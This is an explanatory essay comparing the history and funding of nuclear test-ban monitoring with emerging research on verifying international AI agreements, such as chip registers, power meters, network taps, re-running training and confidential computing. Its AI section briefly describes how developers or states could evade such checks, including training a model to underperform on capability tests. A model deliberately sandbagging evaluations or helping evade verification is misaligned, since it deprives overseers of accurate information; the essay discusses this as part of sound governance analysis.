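Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. President Clinton had set six conditions for American support, one of which was a comprehensive research programme to improve monitoring. Yet money for outside research fell by about a quarter in fiscal 1997, which began a week after the signing.

| Source and use, fiscal 1997 | Amount ($ million) |
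|---|---|
| Defense Department: developing the treaty's data centre | 20.3 |
| Defense Department: outside research | 8.8 |
| Energy Department: satellites | 45.1 |
| Energy Department: seismic methods | 11.6 |
| Energy Department: other monitoring research | 12.9 |

The Energy Department spent nearly all its money at four national laboratories. It gave outside researchers only about $0.4 million, down from roughly $4 million in each of the two previous years. This is hard to reconcile with an account by Rongsong Jih of the State Department. In the conference talk *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (2024), Jih said that the Defense Department handed responsibility for applied seismic research to the Energy Department in 1994 on the understanding that universities and companies could still compete for money.

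The treaty brought a commitment to research and a large bill for building the monitoring system, but university seismologists got less money. The 1997 panel recommended more than $8.8 million a year for outside research and said that funding had been too unstable for a decade. The instability is easy to confirm from the budgets. The recommendation is weaker evidence that research needed more money, since scientists often ask for more.

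The panel argued on technical grounds that a complete ban made monitoring harder. With enough distant stations, seismologists could already detect and identify underground events above magnitude 4.5. For events between magnitude 2 and 4.5, they would have to rely on stations within about 1,000 km, where waves reverberate in the crust and each region needs its own calibration. Calibration takes years, so an agency can't get it done quickly after a suspicious event.

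### Experts with somewhere else to go

One can read the university programme of the 1990s as evidence for or against the value of a thriving civilian field. On the favourable reading, universities went on teaching seismology because students could work on earthquakes, oil exploration and the Earth's interior, so a bad year for test-detection money did not close their departments. When Congress offered new grants in 1991, trained people were available to apply for them. Many of the skills also transfer directly. A seismologist who maps the crust beneath Central Asia to understand its mountains also learns how waves from an explosion there would travel.

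But the same seismologists could turn the money down. NSF's core funding for IRIS alone was by then more than twice the size of the Air Force university programme. The National Research Council does not say what the absent seismologists did instead. Many probably had other projects and saw little reason to build a research group around a grant that might disappear the following year. Without civilian alternatives, more of them would probably have put up with the uncertainty, at least for a while.

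Civilian work also doesn't maintain every skill that test detection requires. Few earthquake researchers need to know how a muffled explosion differs from an ordinary one, or have a reason to study a region with few earthquakes because it contains a test site. If test-detection grants stopped for 20 years, universities would still produce excellent seismologists, but those seismologists would need time to learn the specialized parts of test detection.

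A strong civilian field therefore helps a government that provides steady funding, because it can recruit from many more scientists than it could afford to train itself. If funding is unstable, the scientists with the best alternatives tend to leave. The civilian benefits probably did more to maintain the supply of experts than to protect the budget for employing them in test detection.

### Who pays now

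The research continued after the Senate refused in 1999 to approve the complete test ban. The Defense, Energy and State Departments all still support the research, but no public series comparable to ARPA's old budgets shows how total funding has changed.

The Defense Department pays some universities to run monitoring stations as well as to do research. In 2020 Southern Methodist University (SMU), in Dallas, announced an $18 million award, its largest ever for research. The money supports two arrays, in Texas and Nevada, that record both seismic waves and low-frequency sound. SMU had already done such work for more than 25 years, so at least some university groups have had long-term support. The arrays also record earthquakes and sometimes volcanic eruptions, which the same team can use for civilian research.

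The State Department's spending on seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021, when there were no negotiations on a new test ban. Much of it went to calibrating particular regions, which helps officials assess whether other countries are keeping their commitments. By May 2024 Jih was describing a "fiscally challenging environment" and a search for more sustainable support. Better regional calibration would help in judging a weak signal like the one behind the accusation against China less than two years later.

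The largest recent commitment to universities comes from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which also carried out the September 2026 tunnel explosion. Boyce (2024) reports in *UAF receives funding to enhance nuclear proliferation detection* that the agency awarded $50 million over five years to two groups of universities, one with 12 members led by Georgia Tech and one with 15 led by the University of Tennessee. If the government pays in full, the money will last until about 2029.

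Shared equally, an average of $10 million a year would give each of the 27 universities about $370,000 a year. After inflation, that $10 million is worth about half of what ARPA gave universities in 1983, and it covers a wider subject. The University of Alaska Fairbanks, for example, will look for the faint vibrations and sounds of mining and nuclear reactors as well as small explosions. Its share fully funds two graduate researchers for five years, one working with the university's earthquake centre and the other with a centre that operates nearly two dozen seismic and sound arrays around the world.

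Alaska also has one of the 15 university research centres that the Defense Department has designated for long-term work on military problems. The centre, in Fairbanks, is the only one of the 15 responsible for detecting nuclear proliferation by geophysical methods. Such a centre can keep specialists together between grants better than a series of short contracts can. But this arrangement leaves much of the country's university expertise in a few places that depend on the same government customers.

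## How did other ways of detecting nuclear tests fare?

Work on other ways of detecting nuclear tests also depended mainly on whether a government needed it. Research on infrasound, the very low-pitched sound that explosions make in the air, faded after the 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground. It revived when a complete test ban required a worldwide listening network. The Vela satellites made a famous discovery in astronomy, but too late to affect the decision to build them.

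| Case | Civilian use | Government demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American seismic research, 1970s | Large | Weaker than in the 1960s | Budget fell by most of its value |
| Infrasound, 1963 to early 1990s | Small | Weak, with some revival from 1979 | Research shrank, though some monitoring continued |
| Infrasound since the mid-1990s | Growing | Strong | Governments built a global network |
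| Vela satellites, 1963–1984 | None expected, then a major discovery in 1973 | Strong | Satellites ran until 1984, and others took over the task |
| Blacknest (Britain), since 1961 | Some benefit to general seismology | Lasting | Group still active after 60 years |
| NORSAR (Norway), since 1968 | Earthquake studies and oil exploration | Lasting, first American and later Norwegian | Became an independent research institute |

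### Infrasound after 1963

Infrasound is sound below about 20 oscillations a second, too low for people to hear. Air absorbs less energy from low-pitched sound than from high-pitched, so infrasound from a large explosion can travel thousands of kilometres. The National Research Council's *Infrasonics* (1997) puts the detection range for a 1-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere at 2,000 to 5,000 km. At a typical speed of 300 metres a second, the sound takes almost three hours to travel 3,000 km. A group of four or more pressure sensors can be used to find the direction the sound came from, and the directions from two such groups cross near the source.

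Wind can carry the sound towards a station or keep it from arriving. *Listening for a Boom You Can't Hear* (Blom and Bishop, 2024) describes two chemical explosions that American researchers set off in Nevada in October 2020, less than 72 hours apart. A station to the south detected the first but not the second, because the high-altitude wind that had bent the sound back towards the ground had weakened in between.

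By the 1960s, the United States had a lot of experience with infrasound from more than 450 atmospheric tests. After the 1963 treaty, infrasound mostly supplemented seismic records, and satellites took over part of the search for tests above ground. Blom and Bishop write that infrasound had few other scientific uses, so research shrank in the early 1970s and stayed fairly dormant for decades.

Monitoring declined more slowly than research. Simons (1995), in *Atmospheric Methods for Nuclear Test Monitoring*, writes that several American infrasound networks operated during the 1960s and 1970s, and that the Defense Department had 20 stations around the world at one time. There were still atmospheric tests to detect, because France and China had not signed the treaty, and the last such test took place in 1980. But routine monitoring required few new ideas. American scientists designed a more advanced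 network, but it was never built.

A few civilian scientists kept working on infrasound. In the 1970s NOAA found that instruments could detect infrasound from the strongest thunderstorms more than 1,000 km away, and hoped to use it for tornado warnings. Infrasound studies of volcanoes became more common in the 1980s. *Infrasound and the Infrasonic Monitoring of Atmospheric Nuclear Explosions* (McKisic, 1997) reviews work on 18 sources of infrasound, including avalanches, bridges and the northern lights. McKisic attributes much of this work to the needs of nuclear monitoring, because researchers had to know which other sources might be mistaken for a nuclear explosion.

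The first revival also came from government demand. In 1979, during the talks on a complete ban, the Energy Department began new infrasound research because it expected seismology alone would miss some attempts to hide a test. An underground explosion makes the ground above it rise and fall, which pushes on the air, producing infrasound. Over the next ten years, the department's scientists collected infrasound from more than 60 underground tests in Nevada. They showed that they could detect the tests from several hundred kilometres away and estimate yields after correcting for the wind.

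### A global network from almost nothing

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. *The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty 2019) reports that when the treaty opened for signature in 1996, global seismic networks were already operating, but the world had only a few infrasound research stations, and the treaty called for 60. The designers of the new stations had to work out most of the specifications during the negotiations, and borrowed some from seismology. The Energy Department paid for a 17-month review of past infrasound research, which produced McKisic's report and three others.

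This contrast is the best evidence in these cases that a civilian field helps verification. Earthquake science had given governments and universities a reason to keep seismic stations running and train people to use them. Infrasound had much less civilian support, and the treaty organization certified its first infrasound station only in 2001. It had certified 37 by 2006 and 49 by June 2017. Some of the delay was unrelated to the state of the science. Problems with land, security and politics held up the last stations, and India had its planned station removed from the treaty.

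Civilian research did preserve some expertise. Charles Wilson began studying infrasound at the University of Alaska Fairbanks shortly after the 1963 treaty. Over the following decades, scientists there studied the sounds of volcanoes, meteors and the northern lights. After 1996, Wilson and two colleagues began building stations to help detect secret atmospheric tests. *Infrasonics Program*, by Bedard, Nishiyama and colleagues, describes how NOAA's small infrasound group also combined tornado research with advice on treaty monitoring.

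Larger sums came once the government needed the work. Mitchell (2018), in *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding*, reports that the Alaska group had received nearly $50 million in defence contracts since 2008, about $5 million a year. A new five-year contract could bring up to $46.7 million, about $9 million a year. These contracts covered other monitoring methods as well as infrasound. An infrasound laboratory at the University of Hawaii studies volcanoes and asteroid impacts and also runs two of the treaty's stations. In 2014 it joined a $25 million nuclear-security programme, as the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa (2014) reported in *UH partners on R&D project to improve nuclear arms control technology*.

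The treaty network then made new civilian uses possible. Its stations recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and the eruption of Hunga Tonga in 2022. Scientists can also use infrasound from a known source to estimate winds high in the atmosphere, which other instruments have difficulty measuring. Researchers in South Korea found that their own infrasound array could detect water pouring from a North Korean dam about five hours before the flood arrived. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* describes this as a possible early warning system.

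Civilian science helps the monitors in return. Monitors need to know the winds at many altitudes to predict where infrasound will travel, and modern models of the atmosphere use data from weather forecasting. The standard American model of 1976 did not include seasonal changes, and monitors could not have used it to explain why a station detected one Nevada explosion but missed another two days later.

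Marty calls civilian and scientific uses "essential for supporting the sustainability" of the infrasound network, because no country has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since the stations were built. Regular signals from volcanoes and meteors give station operators a way to check their equipment and scientists a reason to improve it. But Marty works for the CTBTO, which has an interest in showing that its network is useful, and governments committed to the network before most of these uses existed. *Putting an end to nuclear explosions through science*, an undated presentation by Mialle, reports that the CTBTO has a budget of 120 million euros and more than 260 staff. The governments that signed the treaty pay for this budget, which supports three other monitoring methods besides infrasound.

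In 1997 the National Research Council encouraged other uses of the infrasound data, but "without distracting from the primary mission of CTBT monitoring". The condition was sensible because volcanologists would want more stations near volcanoes, while treaty monitoring needs stations that cover the whole world, including places where little happens.

### The satellites that found gamma-ray bursts

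The first two Vela satellites went into orbit on 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. Two government weapons laboratories supplied the instruments. Los Alamos designed the radiation detectors, and Sandia designed the electronics that processed their signals.

A nuclear explosion in space gives off a flash of X-rays, but a country might hide the flash behind a thick shield or the Moon. The explosion's radioactive cloud would spread too far to hide completely, so the Vela satellites also looked for its gamma rays. In 1959 the physicist Stirling Colgate had asked delegates at the test-ban talks whether an exploding star might set off such detectors. Checking for false alarms of this kind eventually led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts.

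*The Weapons-Test Connection*, Eckhardt's 1982 article in a Los Alamos magazine, describes the search. Between May 1967 and August 1968, one satellite recorded 73 events and its partner about 100, but only eight appeared at both satellites within ten seconds of each other. Five of these matched solar flares, which left three unexplained. One of the three, from 2 July 1967, was about 100 times stronger than the background and had the same two peaks on both records.

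To find out where such a burst came from, the scientists compared its arrival times at different satellites. Each pair orbited on opposite sides of a circle about 250,000 km across. If d is the distance between the two satellites, c is the speed of light and Δt is the difference in arrival time, then

cos θ = c × Δt ÷ d

where θ is the angle between the direction of the burst and the line joining the satellites. For a difference of half a second,

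cos θ = 300,000 × 0.5 ÷ 250,000 = 0.6, so θ is about 53 degrees

This places the source somewhere on a ring in the sky. Measurements from a second pair of satellites reduce the ring to one or two possible directions. The early satellites could not time events well enough for this, but those launched in 1969 and 1970 could measure the angle to within about 10 degrees, which was enough to rule out the Earth and the Sun as sources. In 1973 Ray Klebesadel, Ian Strong and Roy Olson of Los Alamos announced 16 gamma-ray bursts from deep space. Astronomers now know that the bursts come from some of the most powerful explosions in the universe.

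The discovery came too late to help get the satellites built. The last pair was launched in April 1970, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. Two months later, the Los Alamos scientists still thought the burst of July 1967 was too uncertain to publish. In March 1971, ARPA handed the programme to the Air Force and declared it complete. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) quotes the reason given in the announcement: "We believe we have now met our technical objectives."

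The Air Force switched off the last Vela satellite in September 1984. The discovery may have made it slightly easier to keep the old satellites running until then, but military need is enough to explain why they ran that long. Instruments on missile-warning and GPS satellites continued to monitor for nuclear explosions. Using satellites the military needed anyway was presumably cheaper than launching dedicated ones.

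Some astronomers suspected that military secrecy had delayed the discovery. Bonnell and Klebesadel (1996), in *A brief history of the discovery of cosmic gamma-ray bursts*, say that neither the data nor the discovery was classified, and that the team spent the years after 1969 checking its results and collecting more. Klebesadel was defending his own work, but the large number of false alarms makes this explanation believable. Eckhardt adds that the team's main job in the 1960s was to keep the satellites working, so looking for something nobody expected could not be a high priority. The monitoring programme paid for the instruments that made the discovery possible, but it also limited the time scientists could spend on astronomy.

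The discovery did benefit the scientists' employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which writes that it led the study of X-rays and gamma rays from space through the 1970s and 1980s and built instruments for satellites around the world. This gave people with the right skills more work, much as earthquake research did for seismologists.

Work on the satellites also had a more ordinary civilian benefit. While preparing for the first launch, two Sandia employees developed a machine that used hot air to smooth the solder on electronic components. Circuit board makers adopted it, and a 1989 estimate put their savings at about $250 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is about two and a half times ARPA's entire seismic research budget for 1970. The savings estimate comes from Sandia's own newspaper and may be too high, but even a much smaller saving would have been valuable.

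But manufacturers did not need Vela to continue once they had the machine. By the time of the estimate, the satellites had been off for five years. Seismologists, by contrast, needed new records from the WWSSN every year, so they had a reason to argue for its upkeep. A civilian benefit is more likely to create lasting supporters if it depends on the programme continuing, although the WWSSN still did not get enough money.

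### Seismologists in Britain and Norway

Britain had nuclear weapons and took part in the test-ban talks, so its government wanted its own experts. Peacock and Bartholomew (2024), in *Seismic Data Archive in the United Kingdom to support Nuclear Test Monitoring*, write that Blacknest became the base for British test monitoring in 1961, with a group there to advise the government. The group belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. It was formerly part of the Ministry of Defence, and later worked for the ministry under a contract with the company that ran the Establishment.

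Blacknest had far fewer people and much less money than the American programme, but its scientists had considerable freedom to choose what to study. During the 1960s they set up an array in Scotland and helped build others in Canada, Australia, India and Brazil. The Canadian and Australian arrays, which came out of one round of test-ban diplomacy, proved useful in another 30 years later and are now part of the treaty's monitoring system.

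The group's research was useful outside test detection too. *Forensic Seismology in the United Kingdom* describes the group's work on arrays and on locating groups of events together, and says that research on explosions contributed to seismology in general. Blacknest's scientists also published openly, so other seismologists could use their methods without helping to pay for them. In 1965 alone, they published articles in *Nature*, *Science* and the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, according to AWE Blacknest's *Blacknest Publications 1958–1997*.

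Blacknest shows that a group can last for more than 60 years with a defence ministry as its main customer. Its work also had scientific benefits, so it doesn't show that a group can survive without them. The programme's small size may have helped, since cutting it would have saved little and left the government more dependent on American advice. Its survival doesn't mean that its budget was always adequate.

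Norway and the United States agreed in 1968 to build NORSAR, a large seismic array in southern Norway, and ARPA paid for much of the early work. NORSAR later became an independent foundation. It serves as Norway's national data centre for the test ban, studies earthquakes and has sold seismic software to the oil industry. Of these cases, it comes closest to having both government and commercial customers. But test detection came first, and the Norwegian government continued to pay for it, so NORSAR's survival does not show that commercial income could have replaced public money.

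### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

Governments could fund test detection without a civilian payoff. ARPA and the Air Force launched all the Vela satellites before anyone announced a gamma-ray burst, and the Energy Department restarted infrasound research in 1979, when it still had few civilian uses. But a civilian payoff did not guarantee funding. ARPA's seismic research was cut in the 1970s even though seismic data had helped establish plate tectonics, and no global infrasound network was built before the treaty required one, despite interest in volcanoes and tornadoes.

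The evidence that scientific benefits help a detection method when a government is also funding it is weaker but fairly consistent. In 1996 seismologists had working global networks and infrasound researchers did not. Civilian research also kept people such as Wilson in the field until governments needed them again. Both examples show science adding to the capacity to do the work, but neither shows that scientific success made officials more willing to fund it.

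These are only five programmes, counting infrasound twice, and they were not independent. The same treaties affected all of them, and American money supported at least four. Differences other than civilian use could also explain their results. Satellites took over part of infrasound's original job, while nothing replaced seismology for detecting underground tests. A single ministry could afford to support Blacknest, but few customers other than a military could have afforded a satellite system.

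The history of infrasound alone can't show whether civilian use or government demand drove its revival, because both were low in the 1970s and both rose after 1996. The order of events suggests it was government demand, since most of the new civilian uses relied on data from stations that governments had already built. Some small detection programmes may also have closed early and left few records. If some of those produced useful civilian results, the comparison overstates how much such results helped programmes survive.

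## What is AI verification research, and who pays for it?

In 1958 the Geneva experts designed a control system before the diplomats had agreed on a test ban. AI verification researchers look for ways to check that developers or states keep agreed limits, and they too are working before a treaty, since none yet limits how states train AI systems. But most of them work for universities, think tanks and small companies, not governments.

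### What an agreement might limit

Developers create a large AI model by running a training program on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. People then use the model by running it on similar chips, a process called inference.

An agreement could limit the computing power used in training, what a model can do, or how people use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such rules. A developer might have to train a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or show that it scores below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. States might also ban the wide release of a model until somebody has tested how much it would help people get weapons of mass destruction.

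Computing power is the easiest of these to define:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Then

operations = 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

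But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, a dangerous model could stay under the limit. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

Whatever the rule, a verifier must check that the operator's declarations about how it uses its chips are accurate and that the declared uses are allowed. It must also make sure there are no large undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones.

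*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which agreements states could verify at the time and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Its lead author works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
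| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could already verify involve sharing things or working together. States could not yet verify a rule about what a rival may do with its own chips, which is the closest equivalent of a test ban.

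### Counting chips

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that combined records of who holds which chips with checks on what the chips have been used for. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker worked out how inspectors could check such records, mainly using methods that had already worked in nuclear arms control.

A verifier would keep a register of chips from the factory to their destruction, pick some at random and ask to see them. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and the verifier checks n of them,

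chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of a country's chips are missing, 150 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But 2 per cent of a million chips is 20,000, twice as many as in the training run above. The verifier would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting that 1,000 chips out of a million were missing.

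These checks need little new technology, so governments could start with newly made chips. But random checks would miss chips that were never registered, and companies have already sold millions. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to trace many of the older chips.

Satellites and intelligence agencies can also look for unregistered data centres, because a large one needs a lot of power and cooling. Detection is harder if developers can spread training over many small sites without losing much efficiency. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers can do this. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are easier to find.

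### Power use and network traffic

Even a complete register would not show what the chips are doing. A verifier could investigate by measuring their electricity use, looking for chips that draw more power than the declared work needs or for declared work that takes suspiciously long.

But a power meter does not count operations. If the operator in the example above reports a utilization of 35 per cent instead of the true 40, an eighth of the work, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, goes unreported. The verifier therefore has to know what utilization the declared work should achieve and how much power it should use. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. A wrong assumption would shift every estimate in the same direction, as the Nevada formula did in Kazakhstan, so taking more measurements would not help.

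A small margin of error might require a separate sensor for every chip. That would mean making and installing millions of sensors, since analysts expected the chipmaker Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

A verifier could also attach network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Training a model usually requires much more of this traffic than running one, so taps might help check whether chips that are allowed only to run models are being used to train them.

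The best taps would capture all the traffic, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to install them. Taps placed farther from the chips are easier to add but miss more of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to share the key.

Researchers disagree about how quickly such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and deploy verification hardware outside the chips after "as little as several months of focused efforts", though they admit that the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues emphasize the unsolved problems of interpreting the data more, and expect that operators could get around most technical checks until much more research is done.

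Engineers have started to test parts of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot the company is building in Sheffield with network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. A test on one rack can show whether the equipment works, but not whether the method would catch cheating in a data centre with thousands of chips.

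### Re-running part of the training

During training, developers save snapshots of the model's weights. A verifier could pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training from the first with the declared program and data, and check whether the result matches the second. Researchers published a version of this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", and Shavit used the idea in 2023.

Even an honest repetition of the training gives slightly different weights, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can vary. The verifier therefore has to accept a near match, which makes some cheating possible. A developer might also invent snapshots for training that never took place, to account for chip time it spent on something else. Researchers have devised tests that catch some fakes, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the general problem as unsolved.

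Secrecy is another obstacle, because a developer's weights and data are among its most valuable property and a rival state would like to steal them. Harack and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from a piece of data. A string does not reveal the data, but it will not match if the developer later produces different data. The developer would hand over commitments to its snapshots during training, and later take the snapshots themselves to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Only the result of the check would leave the building.

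Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the developer controls the building around them and searches people as they leave. Both groups listed constructing such a facility as future work.

### Chips that report on themselves

The chips themselves could provide the most precise records. Some already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. Another feature, secure boot, is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. A chip with both could sign a certificate stating which program and data produced a model.

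A limited version works today. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. But everyone in the pilot wanted it to succeed, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would own the chips, control the building and have years to look for a flaw. The Western experts at Geneva had the same worry about letting a country run its own seismographs.

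The record so far is not encouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each:

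4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* (2026) of its verification research also concludes that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard a halt would be to verify.

### Testing the model and talking to staff

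Enforcing a limit on what models can do requires testing them. The UK institute already tests the most powerful models before release, with the developers' cooperation. An uncooperative developer could substitute a weaker model or train the real one to do badly on the test. MIRI discusses ways to catch a substituted model, but warns that in 2026 AI systems' abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to measure them.

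*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI verification with nuclear inspections. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and any trained expert could confirm the reading. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI model will cause harm. This problem applies less to limits on computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

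Staff are another source of information. A large AI project employs many people, any of whom might report a violation or accidentally reveal one in an interview. Inspectors could start using interviews and whistleblower programmes almost immediately. Nobody knows how well these would work, since a government might be able to run a secret project with a small group of loyal employees. Harack and colleagues therefore think an agreement should not depend on staff alone.

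Most researchers propose to combine several methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that the holes in one slice are covered by the next. If each of three checks has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 3 per cent

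A state that plans to cheat would try to defeat all three together, however, so the true figure would be higher.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argue that letting inspectors into data centres could often substitute for them. The Soviet government resisted such intrusive inspections in the test-ban talks because it feared espionage, and a data centre probably holds more secrets than the site of a suspicious seismic event.

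### Money and people

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimated that total worldwide spending on technical research into AI verification for international agreements had been less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, fewer than three of them with more than five full-time staff. About 15 engineers worked on the subject full-time.

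Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to fund this kind of work, so he had a reason to make the field look small. But he works in the field, and it is small enough that he is unlikely to have missed many large projects. He did not divide the total between governments, philanthropies and companies. The total also leaves out what chipmakers spend on security features for ordinary customers, which is presumably far more and may help verifiers too.

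£15 million is about $20 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. Vela Uniform and related programmes spent about $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, when a dollar bought roughly ten times as much as it does now. All the money ever spent on AI verification would therefore have paid for little more than a month of that research.

More people work on policy and design than on building equipment. Harack's report alone has 27 authors. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, started a workshop on AI treaty verification that about 40 people attended. Some people have worked on more than one report. Miles Brundage, for example, is an author of both the Baker and the Harack reports, so the two reports' agreement on many points is not fully independent.

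At least one government has paid for some AI verification research. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of Nvidia chips while a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo does not name the government or the amount.

Governments have committed much larger sums to AI safety in general. In October 2026 the British government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is eight times Milton's upper estimate for all verification research to date. Milton wants the institute to set up a verification team and thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. But the institute's main job is to test models for dangerous abilities, and the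 new money is not a commitment to treaty verification.

Baker and colleagues suggest three kinds of funder: government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, which once ran Vela Uniform.

### The calls for verification in 2026

Demand grew quickly in the second half of the year. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (the use of AI to build better AI). The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

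The signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed them in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly and proposing three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Amodei called this the key step for making promises verifiable and committed Anthropic to it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

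Embedded evaluators need no new technology, and they can learn things about a company that a power meter could not detect. But they can work only where they are invited. An evaluator at Anthropic cannot tell the US government what a Chinese developer is doing, and China would be unlikely to give American evaluators free access to its laboratories.

Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November Amodei outlined legislation that would make some measures like these compulsory (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Its five elements were risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development. Amodei also welcomed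 the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government could use the hotline to report what it chose, but not to check what the other reported.

Most of these proposals could begin with companies in one country, where a government can demand documents and punish lying. The tools that Baker and Harack describe are for the harder case of two states that do not trust each other. The open letter is the clearest request for money and work on that problem, but it comes from employees and does not itself provide funding.

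### Comparisons with test-ban seismology

Several writers have looked to nuclear testing for guidance. The most detailed comparison is *Proving the Negative* (2026) by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. It starts with the talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and no seismologist had calculated either.

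Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side would need data about the other's chips, but that data could also show how quickly the other side could mobilize its computing power or where its weak points were. Each side would therefore restrict what it shared, leaving doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could cite those doubts to demand more access, increasing the fear of spying. Better AI analysis would make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

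This argument concerns a hypothetical treaty, but parts of it fit the seismic record well. In the 1980s, American officials used real uncertainty about Soviet yields to resist further limits. Seismology avoided the worst of the cycle, though, because a distant seismograph needs no access to a test site and records little besides ground motion. Better seismic data also weakened the case for accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

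The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the complete test ban. Daley finds this hopeful because it suggests that rivals can test equipment together before they agree on a treaty. Daley wants AI researchers to do the same, in much shorter cycles, and to measure how much secret information each method reveals.

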